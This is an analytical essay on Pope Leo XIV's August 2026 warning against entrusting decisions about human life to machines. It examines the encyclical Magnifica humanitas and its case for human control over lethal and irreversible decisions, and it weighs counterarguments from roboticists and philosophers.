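# Pope Leo XIV's warning against entrusting decisions about human life to AI

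## What the pope said on 28 August 2026, and to whom

Leo XIV has led the Catholic Church since May 2025 and is the first pope from the United States. He has made the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) a major theme of his papacy, and he first raised them on his third day in office, according to The Express Tribune's *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (2026), a Reuters report. In May 2026 he published *Magnifica humanitas*, a long teaching letter on AI and the human person. On Friday 28 August 2026, he told a group of officials and scholars at the Vatican that decisions about human life were passing to machines, and he asked whether humanity risked becoming the victim of its own inventions. That speech, the August address, is short and mostly courteous. It was not an order to the world's governments, though a newsletter headline that day presented it as one.

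### The Institute and its conference in Rome

The pope also heads a government, the Holy See, which exchanges ambassadors with other states and takes part in international bodies. The Holy See Press Office's *Bilateral Relations of the Holy See* (2001) lists diplomatic relations with 184 states. The Holy See is also a member of the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, the organisation Leo was addressing.

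The Institute dates from 1930 and brings together civil servants and academics who study public administration. *International Institute of Administrative Sciences (IIAS)*, a set of slides from about 2022 by Balthasar, one of the Institute's vice-presidents, describes it as an association under Belgian law with a secretariat in Brussels and 30 member states, some of which are not Western-style democracies. The slides list the Holy See under "other subjects of international law", a category it has almost to itself. The Institute has held consultative status at the United Nations' Economic and Social Council since 1947. Its role is advisory, and it has no power to direct any government.

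Leo spoke of the members' "annual conference", but the meeting that had just ended in Rome was that of the Institute's European branch, the European Group for Public Administration (EGPA). The Institute (IIAS) counted 620 participants from 60 countries at Sapienza University from 24 to 27 August, and scheduled its own 2026 conference for Seoul in November. Pereira's *IIAS Announces Its 2026 Conference Calendar* had listed further off-campus events for Friday 28 August, the day of the papal audience.

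The theme of the Rome conference was "Public Governance for the Common Good: Human Intelligence Serving the Global Community". The chair of EGPA, Noemi Rossi, explained the second half of the title in a welcoming message on its conference page. She wrote that public bodies' growing reliance on algorithms and data makes it plainer that human intelligence is irreplaceable, because machines can support a decision but cannot take over judgment, moral responsibility or the collective weighing of priorities. Leo's audience had therefore spent four days on a version of his argument before he spoke.

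### The address, in order

The speech is fewer than 600 words long in English. The Vatican's website carries it in French and Italian, with the Italian titled *Discorso ai membri dell'“Institut International des Sciences Administratives”* (Leo XIV, 2026). The Holy See Press Office issued an English text the same day, *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”* (Leo XIV, 2026). A different English version circulated in the press. It quotes Leo as speaking of innovations "in AI, in artificial intelligence", a repetition that suggests someone transcribed the speech by ear. The three versions agree in substance, though the Italian is more pointed than the official English in a couple of places.

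Leo began with the Institute's origins in the economic crisis around 1930 and described its mission with an adapted quotation from Pius XII, who had addressed the Institute's international congress in August 1950. In the French original, *Discours aux participants au VIIIe Congrès international des sciences administratives* (1950), Pius XII asked whether the administrators' profession was not an unceasing appeal to conscience, aimed at adapting "la vie de l'État", the life of the State, to changing times. In Leo's version, the conscience belongs to the political authorities, and social life needs adapting. This presents the Institute's members as advisers to people in power, the role Leo gave them for the rest of the speech.

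Pius had gone on to make a point closer to Leo's subject, which Leo left out. He deplored the almost unbroken growth of state power in his time and warned of the damage if pure technicians of organisation had the last word in public affairs, which he insisted belongs to people who understand what the State is for. The warning would fit in Leo's August address if it were about software instead of technicians. But Pius feared a state that was too strong, while Leo complains a few paragraphs later in his address that the state is too weak to manage the companies that own the technology.

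After the quotation, Leo turned to the conference. He interpreted its theme as an appeal for balance in the use of digital technologies and linked it to the appeal in his encyclical. His next two sentences made the news. In the first, he said that the speed of innovation in AI leads people to ask whether it will be possible to control these machines in future, and whether man risks becoming "vittima delle proprie invenzioni", the victim of his own inventions. In the second, he said that one of today's serious problems is that, in the Press Office's English version, "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines".

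These two statements need different kinds of evidence. The first is an open question about the future, which Leo did not answer here or later in the speech. The second is a claim about the present. He made it without qualification, gave no examples or figures, and did not say which machines or decisions he meant.

He then praised the meeting for reaffirming the "irreplaceable nature of human intelligence", which is almost Rossi's phrase, and said that the members' reflections could help the authorities make decisions in this field. Here he quoted paragraph 106 of *Magnifica humanitas*, which says that asking for prudence, rigorous checks and sometimes a slower adoption of AI does not mean opposing progress.

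The quotation matters partly because it comes from an encyclical, a formal teaching letter that ranks among the most authoritative texts a pope issues. Leo signed this one, his first, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, and the Vatican published it ten days later, according to Leo XIV's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the Catholic news agency CNS, called the contents of the 82-page letter authoritative teaching. A speech to visitors has much less weight. Popes often receive groups like the Institute, and what they say to them usually applies or repeats teaching that they have set out elsewhere. The line about prudence therefore has the encyclical's authority, while the line about decisions and machines, which Leo did not present as a quotation, has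 only that of a speech.

Leo then said it was important to define an ethic ("un'etica") to accompany the use of these tools, which he said are unfortunately concentrated in the hands of large economic and technological players. He added that the State "fa fatica a controllare" (struggles to control) them. The Press Office has "struggles to regulate", a reasonable translation, but in Italian Leo used the same verb, *controllare*, for the machines that people may be unable to control in future. He then demanded that nobody sacrifice the good of the human family to private interests.

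At the end of the speech, he encouraged the members to continue their research and find ways to help public administration humanise digital technologies and use them to serve life and peace. He quoted his predecessor Francis's message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, which described a duty to direct scientific and technical research towards peace and the common good. He closed with a prayer for the members, who he knew were sometimes discouraged.

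### What it means to entrust a decision to a machine

Leo did not define his central phrase. An algorithm is a set procedure for getting from information to a result. In an algorithmic decision, a computer applies such a procedure to a particular case, and the output settles, or helps to settle, what happens next. The procedure may be a rule that somebody wrote, such as refusing a permit to anyone under 18. It may also be a pattern that a program has extracted from thousands of past cases, which is how most current AI works. Even the makers of such a program can find it hard to explain its result in a particular case.

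Delegation here means giving a machine a decision that a person used to make, and it comes in degrees. At the lowest degree, the machine only advises, as when a navigation app proposes a route that the driver can take or ignore. At the next, the machine decides but a person can overrule it, as when adaptive cruise control sets the car's speed unless the driver touches a pedal. At the highest, the machine decides alone. Traffic lights control junctions where a police officer once waved the cars through, and nobody reviews each change from red to green. The degree of delegation is separate from the gravity of the decision. People are content to delegate small decisions fully, and some larger ones too.

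The Italian verb in Leo's sentence is *affidare*, to entrust or hand over. The word fits a machine that decides, even if a human can veto the decision, better than one that advises. Rossi drew the same line in her welcoming message, accepting machines that support decisions and rejecting machines that replace judgment. Leo would probably agree, but he did not say so in the August address.

"Decisions concerning human life" is just as open to interpretation. It can mean decisions about who lives and who dies, such as the choice of a target in war, or decisions about how people live, such as those on pensions, school places and residence permits, which the administrators he was talking to handle every day. The encyclical's rule is narrower and opposes giving machines lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions. A listener who knew the encyclical might have understood the phrase in the narrow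 sense, though a civil servant from a benefits office might well have understood it in the wide one.

### The headline and the correction

On the day of the speech, Christopher Hale published *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (Hale, 2026) in *Letters from Leo*, his newsletter on the pope and American politics. The headline continued, "Stop Entrusting Human Lives to Artificial Intelligence". The address contains no such sentence, either in Italian or in the Press Office's English version.

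Hale's most obvious addition was the command. Leo described a problem and called it serious, but he did not tell anyone to stop. Hale also changed the addressee. Leo was speaking to scholars and civil servants, and he mentioned governments as authorities the Institute's work might help and as states that have difficulty controlling the technology. Finally, Hale replaced "decisions concerning human life" with "human lives", which encourages a life-and-death reading that Leo had left open.

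The headline is wrong as a report of this speech, though it has some basis as a summary of Leo's whole teaching on AI and killing. He called the practice a grave problem, so he presumably wants less of it, and the encyclical does prohibit leaving lethal decisions to AI. A government that took the headline literally would have to withdraw every system that makes important decisions about people. But Leo quoted a passage about adopting AI prudently and sometimes more slowly, which assumes that adoption will continue.

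Hale's article is more accurate than its headline. It opened with the sentence on decisions and machines, quoted the question about control, identified the Institute correctly, and summed up Leo's request in the subtitle as an assignment "to humanize the machines". Hale used the press wording, which has "one of the serious problems today" where the Press Office has "facing us today". Gulf Coast Catholic's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Entrusting Human-life Decisions to Machines* used the same version of that sentence, under a headline that stays within what Leo said. The headline of Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI* also stays within what he said, and the article put the praise first and the warning second, and quoted the official English. The Diocese of Hallam's *Pope: Good of the human family cannot be sacrificed to private interests* is a reposted summary that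 led with the companies.

Leo's requests were fairly modest. He asked the Institute to continue research that helps the authorities make good decisions and helps public administration humanise the technology, and he called for an ethic for the use of these tools. He did not say who should write that ethic or what should happen to a government or company that ignored it.

Leo gave the address on Friday 28 August and returned to the subject in September. At his general audience on Wednesday 16 September, he spoke of a risk that people will get used to delegating to algorithms decisions that belong to the human conscience alone (*Text of Pope Leo's Sept. 16 general audience*, Leo XIV, 2026). These remarks are similar enough to the August address that the two could be confused. On Friday 25 September, *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a separate speech to the United Nations' cultural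 agency, in which Leo argued that AI can correlate data but cannot answer what life means.

### The first warning, a week earlier

Hale called the 28 August address Leo's second AI warning in a week. Leo gave the first on Friday 21 August, when he received the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose members were in Rome from 20 to 23 August to discuss human dignity and AI. The network dates from 2010 and offers Christians in public office religious formation, expert teaching and contact with one another, according to *AI must serve common good, not dominate humanity, pope tells lawmakers* (Arocho Esteves, 2026).

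Leo asked the legislators for laws in *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (Leo XIV, 2026), and said their task was to guide innovation wisely, not to hinder it. He said legislation should protect users from exploitation, keep personal information private, make the use of new technologies transparent and strengthen democratic institutions. He repeated the call in paragraph 106 of the encyclical for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight" and a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility. He said the oversight could be local, national or international and should, among other things, prevent any single ideology or interest from dictating the values built into AI systems. He did not propose a particular regulator or any penalties.

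The most quoted passage of that speech describes "a subtle form of domination when algorithms decide who is seen, who remains invisible". Social media platforms, for example, hold far more posts than any user could read, so a program scores the posts and shows the highest first. Users are unlikely to see those that score low. The ranking is fully delegated to the program, since no editor reviews each one before it appears, though a single ranking is seldom a matter of life and death. Leo listed this domination beside two other abuses: digital platforms that shape public debate without accountability, and the subordination of workers' dignity to the optimisation of systems.

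Leo said that poorer nations may come to depend more and more on the technology of richer ones, and that innovation could then become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism". *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026), a report for *Fortune*, combined this idea with domination by algorithms in its headline. Leo separated them in the speech, describing colonialism as a danger to guard against and domination by algorithms as already here.

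He said about as much about the family as about law. He called the family the first school of humanity, where people learn "trust before calculation". He feared that AI could weaken it by reducing relationships to data and simulations, by flooding the young with content that distorts desire, or through economic models that leave households insecure. He asked the legislators for policies to support marriage, parents and the young.

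Leo read to both audiences that week from paragraph 106 of *Magnifica humanitas*, but he chose different sentences. He read the one about prudence and a slower pace to the administrators, who put systems into use, and the one about legal frameworks and oversight to the legislators. He came closer to making a demand on states in his speech to the legislators.

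## The pope's case against machine decisions on life and death

In August Leo told the administrators that entrusting decisions about human life to machines was a serious problem, but he did not explain why. He had given his reasons in May, in the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026, the Vatican's official English version). They appear in paragraphs 99 to 105, which cover what AI is and how employers, lenders and public services use it, and in paragraphs 182 to 200, which cover war. Leo does not set out his reasoning in steps, and he leaves one step unstated, but a reader can reconstruct it fairly easily.

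### The argument in steps

1. AI systems process data. They can outdo people in speed and calculation, but they have no moral conscience and bear no responsibility for the consequences (paragraph 99).
2. Moral judgment is more than calculation. It takes conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person (paragraph 198).
3. AI systems therefore cannot make moral judgments.
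4. A decision to kill, or to do other harm that nobody can undo, calls for a moral judgment by whoever takes it.
5. People therefore may not entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to AI systems (paragraph 198).

Leo states his conclusion and his claims about data and moral judgment, but not the premise that killing calls for a moral judgment by whoever decides on it. The argument fails without that premise, because people do let machines that can't tell right from wrong control some things, such as traffic at a junction.

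Leo says that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know "from within" what love, work or friendship mean. He grants that they learn, but calls their learning a statistical adaptation to data and feedback. A program in training adjusts its internal numbers so that its outputs better fit the examples. He sees this as entirely different from how people learn, which is through making choices and mistakes, forgiving and being faithful.

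In paragraph 198, Leo rejects the idea of "artificial moral agents", machines that would tell right from wrong more consistently than people do. He does not dispute that they could be more consistent, but he argues that consistent calculation is still not judgment. His argument concerns who may decide, whatever the error rate, so it would apply even to a weapon that made half as many mistakes as soldiers do. Technical progress therefore does not weaken the argument. But Leo still needs to answer anyone who thinks that fewer wrongful deaths should settle the matter, and he does not do so in these paragraphs.

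Leo does not say why he draws the line at irreversible decisions. The reason is probably that a reversible mistake leaves time for a person to notice, judge and correct it, while a killing cannot be undone. The line also fits his remark about civil life that automated systems do not know the hope that people can change, since killing someone ends that hope.

Leo also warns about how AI affects the people who use it. In paragraph 182 he fears that technology detached from ethics will make decisions about life and death faster and more impersonal, and will make force look like an immediate option. In paragraph 183 he adds that AI can shield people from responsibility and reduce the enemy to a statistic. Paragraph 197 concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Leo repeats the Holy See's observation that war becomes more "feasible"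 as these weapons become easier to use, which conflicts with the principle that armed force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence.

These are predictions about how governments and armies will behave, and evidence could support or refute them. They would still apply if a machine had a conscience, and they apply to programs that only recommend targets as well as to those that fire. Leo concedes in paragraph 183 that AI can also improve defence and the protection of civilians, but he offers no evidence for weighing these benefits against the effects he predicts. He may think he needs none, because his argument from conscience does not depend on which is greater, but a reader who rejects that argument would need the evidence.

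### What Leo requires of armies

Leo writes in paragraph 199 that a general appeal to ethics is not enough, and he gives three criteria for judging AI in war. One is that the chain of responsibility must be identifiable and verifiable, and it includes the people who design, train, authorise and use the technology. If a drone destroys a bus because its software mistook it for a troop carrier, investigators should be able to find out who chose the training images, who approved the drone for a road with civilian traffic, and who launched it, and each of these people should answer for their part.

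Leo's next criterion is what he calls the "moral timeframe" for making judgments. AI speeds decisions up, and he holds that speed and efficiency should never be the supreme motive for irreversible decisions in war. He sets no minimum time. Defence is the hard case, since a ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, so navies use guns that can fire automatically. The criterion probably doesn't apply when these guns shoot at missiles, because missiles carry no people. It would apply if the approaching object were a piloted aircraft, or if an army gave speed as its reason for automating attacks.

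The remaining criterion is the identification and protection of civilians. Those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants or ignore the effect on defenceless populations. Leo adds that any technology that makes it easier to attack without seeing human faces lowers the moral threshold of conflict. This applies equally to artillery and high-altitude bombing, so his objection is to modern war in general, which AI makes worse. Telling soldiers from civilians is partly a matter of performance, and a good enough machine might do it well. But even a machine that did it perfectly would not satisfy paragraph 198, so this criterion matters mainly for systems that help a person decide.

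In paragraph 200, Leo derives from these criteria three requirements that he calls non-negotiable. One is that every system used in war must allow people to retrace how it reached a decision, so that blame does not fall on "the machine". This may be the strictest demand in the passage, because Leo himself says in paragraph 98 that the internal processes of current AI systems remain unknown. If retracing a decision means explaining each step inside the program, armies would have to give up most modern AI, including programs that only advise. On a milder reading, they would have to keep records of what data went in, what came out, and who acted on it. The milder reading seems better, because Leo's stated purpose is to keep the blame on people, and such records would partly achieve that. However, an officer could have a perfect record of a recommendation and still not know why the program made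 it.

Leo also requires that the decision to use lethal force remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". This rules out a machine that decides alone. It also seems to rule out a machine that attacks unless someone vetoes the attack, at least when that person has too little time or information to use the veto properly. A machine that only advises meets the requirement, but Leo's warning against "opaque" processes, in the same sentence, still applies to it.

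The last requirement is a shared framework, including at the international level, to curb the technological arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive. Leo does not say here whether he means a treaty, and he does not name any weapon the framework should ban.

An army could meet all these conditions and still not have Leo's approval. He writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable, and in paragraph 192 he calls the theory of "just war" outdated, while keeping the right to self-defence in the strictest sense. In his view, human control is necessary for a lawful use of force but far from sufficient to make it right. A reader who thinks that some wars are just can still accept the rule about machines, because the argument from conscience does not depend on Leo's view of war.

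### Jobs, credit and public services

Leo makes a separate argument about civil life, which draws on Francis's 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*. Francis used the phrase "technocratic paradigm" there for the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. Leo thinks AI spreads this habit quickly.

In paragraph 102, the pope warns that decisions on employment, credit, access to public services and a person's reputation risk being "fully delegated" to automated systems. He objects that these systems lack compassion, mercy and forgiveness, and can therefore exclude people in new ways. In paragraph 103, he argues that when an algorithm selects who is worthy and nobody bears responsibility for the judgment, political responsibility disappears as well. He adds that the people it excludes find it hard to object because the result looks neutral and objective.

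Leo denies that technology is neutral. He writes in paragraph 104 that every technical tool embodies choices and priorities through what it measures, ignores and optimises, and through how it classifies people. For example, a bank that builds a program to approve loans has to decide what counts as success. If it picks repayment on schedule, the program learns from past borrowers and gives a low score to anyone who resembles those who fell behind. An applicant who missed payments during an illness and has since recovered may get a low score because of what the bank chose to measure, even if the bank bears her no ill will and the clerk uses the program exactly as its makers intended.

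In paragraph 105, Leo places responsibility on people at every stage, from designers to users, so he would partly agree with a defender of neutrality who blamed the bank and not the program. But he rejects the idea that ethics begins when someone picks up the finished tool. He says this of every tool, so it holds for a speed bump as much as for a loan program. Drivers can see what a speed bump is for, but applicants cannot see what a loan program has learned, and often the bank cannot either.

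The part about mercy is harder to assess. A benefits clerk who overlooks a missed deadline because the applicant's husband has just died is showing mercy. She may also be breaking a rule she applies to others, and there are good reasons to distrust officials who make exceptions for people they pity. The obvious remedy is to write the exception into the rules, so that everyone recently bereaved gets an extra month. A program can apply that rule as well as a clerk, perhaps more reliably. Leo would presumably say that the mercy then lies with the people who wrote the rule, and he does describe mercy and forgiveness as "real political actions", not mere appearances. But no list of exceptions covers every case, so in practice his point is that an applicant whose trouble nobody foresaw needs a person to appeal to.

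Leo objects when banks and public offices delegate decisions entirely to AI, exclude people without appeal, or make judgments for which nobody answers, but he does not ask them to stop using AI. In paragraph 105 he asks for accountability, meaning that people can identify who must justify a decision, monitor it, challenge it if necessary and remedy any harm. In paragraph 108 he adds that AI that affects public goods and fundamental rights needs clear criteria and effective oversight. An office that met these conditions could keep using the software, but an army could not satisfy him by adding an appeals process to a weapon that kills by itself.

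### What a reader without religious belief can accept

Leo writes as a Christian, but most of the case against lethal machines does not depend on Christian belief. Christians and non-Christians mostly agree that AI systems bear no responsibility. A court cannot usefully punish a program, and few victims would accept its apology as amends.

His claim that AI systems have no experiences at all is more contentious, because some philosophers and researchers think it an open question whether a program could feel anything. Leo is sure that it could not, partly because machines lack a "spiritual perspective", which a secular reader may not recognise as a reason. His certainty is also hard to reconcile with his admission that nobody yet knows much about what happens inside these systems. The argument could rest instead on the weaker premise that nobody has good grounds for relying on a machine's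 conscience. But that premise would support a rule only for as long as the doubt lasts, and Leo appears to mean a permanent one.

Whether readers accept the claim that moral judgment is more than calculation depends more on their moral theory than on their religion. Followers of Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat a person merely as a means, can accept it without appealing to God. Many utilitarians cannot accept it, because they hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. On their view, working out the consequences is a large part of moral judgment, and there would be a case for letting a machine do it if the machine did it better.

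In Leo's thinking, recognising the other as a person has a religious root. In *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*, the Italian text of his September speech to UNESCO, Leo XIV (2026) speaks of the inalienable dignity of every human being "creato a immagine di Dio", created in God's image. Human rights law uses the idea of dignity without that foundation, and soldiers of any religion or none can recognise the target in their gunsight as a person. A secular reader can accept that people have dignity without accepting Leo's explanation of why they have it.

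Leo's argument also assumes, without stating it, that whoever decides to kill must make a moral judgment. If a program gave more accurate verdicts than juries in capital cases, many people who would welcome it as an adviser would still object if it passed a death sentence with no judge present. They would feel that the state owes the accused a person who considers the case and is accountable for the result. Readers who share that reaction already hold something close to Leo's premise, whatever they believe about God. Readers who would simply want the more accurate verdict have little reason to accept his conclusion about weapons.

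A soldier who kills without the moral judgment Leo describes has failed at something he could have done, and others can blame him for it, whereas a machine that lacks this capacity has not failed at anything. This difference is a reply to the objection that soldiers often kill without such judgment too. They fire at coordinates, out of fear, or because someone ordered them to, and may not recognize the other as a person, so it seems odd to forbid machines to kill for lacking the same judgment. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gaps" when discussing whether killing by machines leaves nobody to blame for some harms.

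It is also unclear when anyone makes the decision. A commander might send an autonomous weapon into an area ten kilometres square for two hours to destroy tanks. A defender of the weapon could argue that the commander decided to kill the tank crews and the machine only found them, much as a homing torpedo finds a ship. A critic could answer that the commander did not know whether there were any tanks, or who would be standing next to them, so nobody judged the attack that took place. Leo's wording favours the critic, since it is hard to recognise people as persons without knowing they are there. But the same objection applies to a minefield, and Leo does not say how much a commander must know about an attack for it to count as his own decision.

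### How far "irreversible" reaches

The Vatican's English text refers to "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions". "Otherwise irreversible" could cover very little or a great deal, and Leo gives no examples.

The same type of decision can be reversible for one person and irreversible for another, and often nobody knows which it will be when a program produces its answer. If a hospital program refuses a patient a hip replacement, she can appeal and have the operation later, though the months of pain can't be undone. If it refuses her a new liver, she may die before anyone hears the appeal. A court can order the government to bring back a person it deported, but the order can't help if that person has been killed in the meantime. A refused loan usually does little lasting damage, but it can cause a family to lose its house.

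On a workable reading of "irreversible", Leo's rule would cover decisions that carry a serious risk of grave harm which no appeal could repair in time, such as withholding urgent treatment or deporting someone to a country where he may be killed. It would leave out most decisions on credit and jobs. The rule must cover more than killing, or the words "or otherwise irreversible" would add nothing. But if it covered every harm with some lasting effect, it would forbid nearly all automated decisions, which Leo plainly does not intend, since he asks only for responsibility and appeal in civil life.

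The rule also needs to exclude some automatic safety devices. Some public defibrillators analyse a patient's heart rhythm and deliver a shock without waiting for anyone to press a button, and car airbags go off with no human decision. Both machines act on matters of life and death, their actions are irreversible, and neither has a conscience. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong to rely on them, and it would be surprising if Leo did. He must mean decisions to harm someone or to withhold something a person needs. That still leaves hard cases, such as a driverless car that has to swerve towards one person or another.

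The context supports reading the rule narrowly, as limited to war. It appears in a passage headed "Weapons and artificial intelligence", and in the next paragraph Leo refers to "the irreversible decisions made in the context of war". But the sentence itself does not mention that limit, and he could easily have written only "lethal decisions".

Leo XIV's August phrase, "decisions concerning human life", can cover everyday administration, so it is wider than the rule on any reading of "irreversible". But using a wider phrase to describe the problem does not widen the prohibition. A statement of 30 October partly clarifies what he wants for the wider group of decisions. Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that Leo wanted effective human oversight of every decision that touches "human life, freedom, and the use of force". Oversight is a weaker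 demand than a ban on delegation, since a person can oversee decisions that a machine makes.

Together, these texts suggest a rough scale. A person must make any decision to kill, and at least some other decisions whose harm can't be undone. People must oversee other decisions that affect life and freedom. For decisions about jobs, loans and services, someone must be responsible and the person affected must be able to appeal. Leo has not set out such a scale and may not think of his teaching this way, but it makes the encyclical consistent with the August address without stretching the meaning of either.

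### Building values into machines

At the end of paragraph 198, Leo writes that the ban does not make it less important to instill "values and sound judgment" in AI systems, as far as possible, and to allow AI models to establish appropriate boundaries. In paragraph 111, he appeals directly to developers to embed values in what they make, and tells them that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity.

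It is hard to see how anyone could give machines sound judgment if they cannot make moral judgments. Paragraph 99 suggests a way to resolve this apparent contradiction, because Leo accepts there that AI can imitate functions of human intelligence, often very well. A program can imitate good judgment by producing outputs like those of a decent person, and that is worth having even if the program has no conscience. Leo's stated aim is a "moral ecosystem" in which people can better listen to their own consciences.

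In practice, Leo seems to allow a machine to refuse an order to kill but not to give one. Suppose an officer orders a strike and the targeting software declines because the building is a hospital. The software has applied a limit that people set, and the officer still has to decide what to do next. If the software ordered the strike itself, no person would have judged whether to carry it out. This distinction makes sense in most cases, though a refusal can also lead to deaths, for example if the software mistakes a missile launcher for an ambulance and the missile then hits a town. Leo does not discuss such cases, but he does say in paragraph 107 that giving machines values is not enough unless society can openly discuss whose values they are.

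### From Francis to Leo

Francis had already outlined both of Leo's arguments, the one about war and the one about civil life, in his January 2024 peace message on AI, which Leo quoted in August. Francis argued that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects, because the human capacity for moral judgment is more than a set of algorithms. He asked for meaningful human oversight of weapons and a binding international treaty on AI. He also worried about programs that might decide who gets a mortgage, a job or political asylum.

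In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He said that a machine can choose among options by applying criteria or statistics, but that only human beings can decide, and that deciding takes wisdom and a weighing of what matters. He asked the leaders to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban them, and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

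The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, in January 2025. *Antiqua et nova* argues that the word "intelligence" is misleading when applied to AI, where it refers only to performing tasks, because human intelligence also involves the body, relationships and a search for truth. The note holds that only a human being is a moral agent. It warns that autonomous weapons make war easier to undertake, a point Leo repeats in paragraph 197, and says that decisions about a patient's treatment must stay with people. Catholic teaching had therefore extended the rule beyond war before Leo wrote his encyclical, which gives some support for reading "otherwise irreversible" to include medicine.

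Leo's main addition is authority, since an encyclical ranks above the earlier peace message, summit speech and note from two departments. He also drew a more exact line. Francis had told the G7 that decision-making must always be left to the human person, which, taken literally, would rule out even routine automation such as traffic lights. Leo confined the prohibition to lethal and irreversible decisions and attached conditions that a military lawyer could check. In one respect he asked for less, since the framework he proposes in paragraph 200 is vaguer than the ban and treaty Francis had requested.

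Pope Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May. The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that conversations with industry leaders had led him to conclude that AI "needs to be disarmed". Among them were "very troubling voices" who had warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. He did not name the people he had spoken to.

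### The general audience and UNESCO

Leo returned to the subject of delegating decisions at his general audience on 16 September, while explaining a passage on human community from *Gaudium et spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 document on the Church's place in the modern world. He said that technology was opening new possibilities and bridging distances, but that relationships were becoming less personal and more virtual. In the same sentence, he warned about getting used to delegating decisions of conscience.

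The worry about habit is new. The encyclical's argument depends on what machines lack, and it would apply to a single delegated killing. Habit forms in people over many small decisions, none of which need be lethal or irreversible. Someone who lets a program choose his news, then his route, then the candidates for a job may find it natural to let one choose whom to believe or help. Leo did not say which decisions belong to conscience alone, so the remark is hard to apply. It does suggest that he wants people to keep making some decisions themselves even where the harm would be slight.

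On 25 September, Leo XIV spoke at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, on the first papal visit there since 1980. He said it was paradoxical to call computers intelligent while people struggled to recognise one another's dignity. Society judges human lives by efficiency, he said, and those it no longer considers productive "are rejected and discarded" (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’*). Earlier that day, he had warned President Emmanuel Macron of a "paradise of machines" invading daily life, according to Stanciuc.

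Leo also said at UNESCO that a person's worth does not depend on what he or she can do. This supports his case because a program that ranks applicants or patients has to rank them by something it can measure, and if worth does not depend on ability or output, no such ranking can show who deserves more. Likewise, if ability does not give someone the standing to judge another person's life, a machine does not gain that standing by becoming more able.

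## The case for letting machines decide where they do better

A patient choosing between two surgeons will usually want the one whose patients survive more often, and will care much less about how that surgeon makes decisions. Defenders of machine decisions say the same holds when one of the candidates is a machine. They argue that a person whose life is at stake cares most about the chance that the decision will be right. If a machine is right more often, more people die when a person keeps the decision. Leo's claim that greater ability gives nobody the standing to judge a life does not really answer this argument, because the patient wants protection and hasn't asked for a judgment of her worth.

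The argument does not depend on utilitarianism. Someone who does not yet know whether he will be among the victims has a selfish reason to want whichever decider gives him the best odds. If the machine lowers the risk for each person, everyone has that reason, and nobody loses out for the sake of the rest. The law of war has a related rule. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapons. A commander who had a machine that was better at telling civilians from combatants, and did not use it, might have to justify that choice.

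Whether any machine does lower the risk, and for whom, is a factual question.

### Ronald Arkin's case for robots in war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument for lethal machines in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), a book that grew out of research funded by the US Army. He argued that robots, though imperfect, could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and he thought soldiers' record was poor. He cited a 2006 Army survey of American troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating them.

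Most of Arkin's reasons concern what a robot lacks. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast has to weigh his own life against those of a family that may be inside, and he may well fire. A robot has no life to protect, so its makers can program it to wait until the threat is confirmed, even if the car blows it up. It also has no dead friends to avenge. Arkin added that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, citing the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. He also thought that robots working beside soldiers could record and report crimes that comrades would cover up.

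Arkin designed a program, the "ethical governor", to sit between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It blocks any attack that a rule forbids or that no order requires. Otherwise, it searches for the weapon and aim expected to do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if that harm would still be out of proportion to the military gain. Another component tracks a number he called guilt, which rises when an attack does more damage than forecast. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons. In one simulation, the governor stopped an aircraft from firing on fighters gathered in a cemetery, because its rules protected the site.

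The simulations largely assumed that the robot could identify what it was looking at. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey has long objected that this is often the hardest part in a real war, because fighters hide among civilians and wear the same clothes. Arkin's list of missing emotions is also one-sided. A robot that lacks fear also lacks pity, which has sometimes led soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd. Robots might follow the law more closely than soldiers do if their army wants to obey it, but they would also be more likely to carry out a massacre if ordered to.

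In 2013 Arkin supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet his standard. He and Leo therefore agree that armies should not use them for now, but they disagree about what should happen if the weapons meet that standard.

### Artificial moral agents

Leo rejects by name the idea of an "artificial moral agent", a term philosophers have used for quite different things. In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), James Moor distinguished machines whose makers built good behaviour into them, such as an autopilot, from machines that represent ethical rules and reason with them. Arkin's governor would be a simple example of the second kind. Moor reserved "full ethical agent" for a being with consciousness, intentions and free will, such as an ordinary adult.

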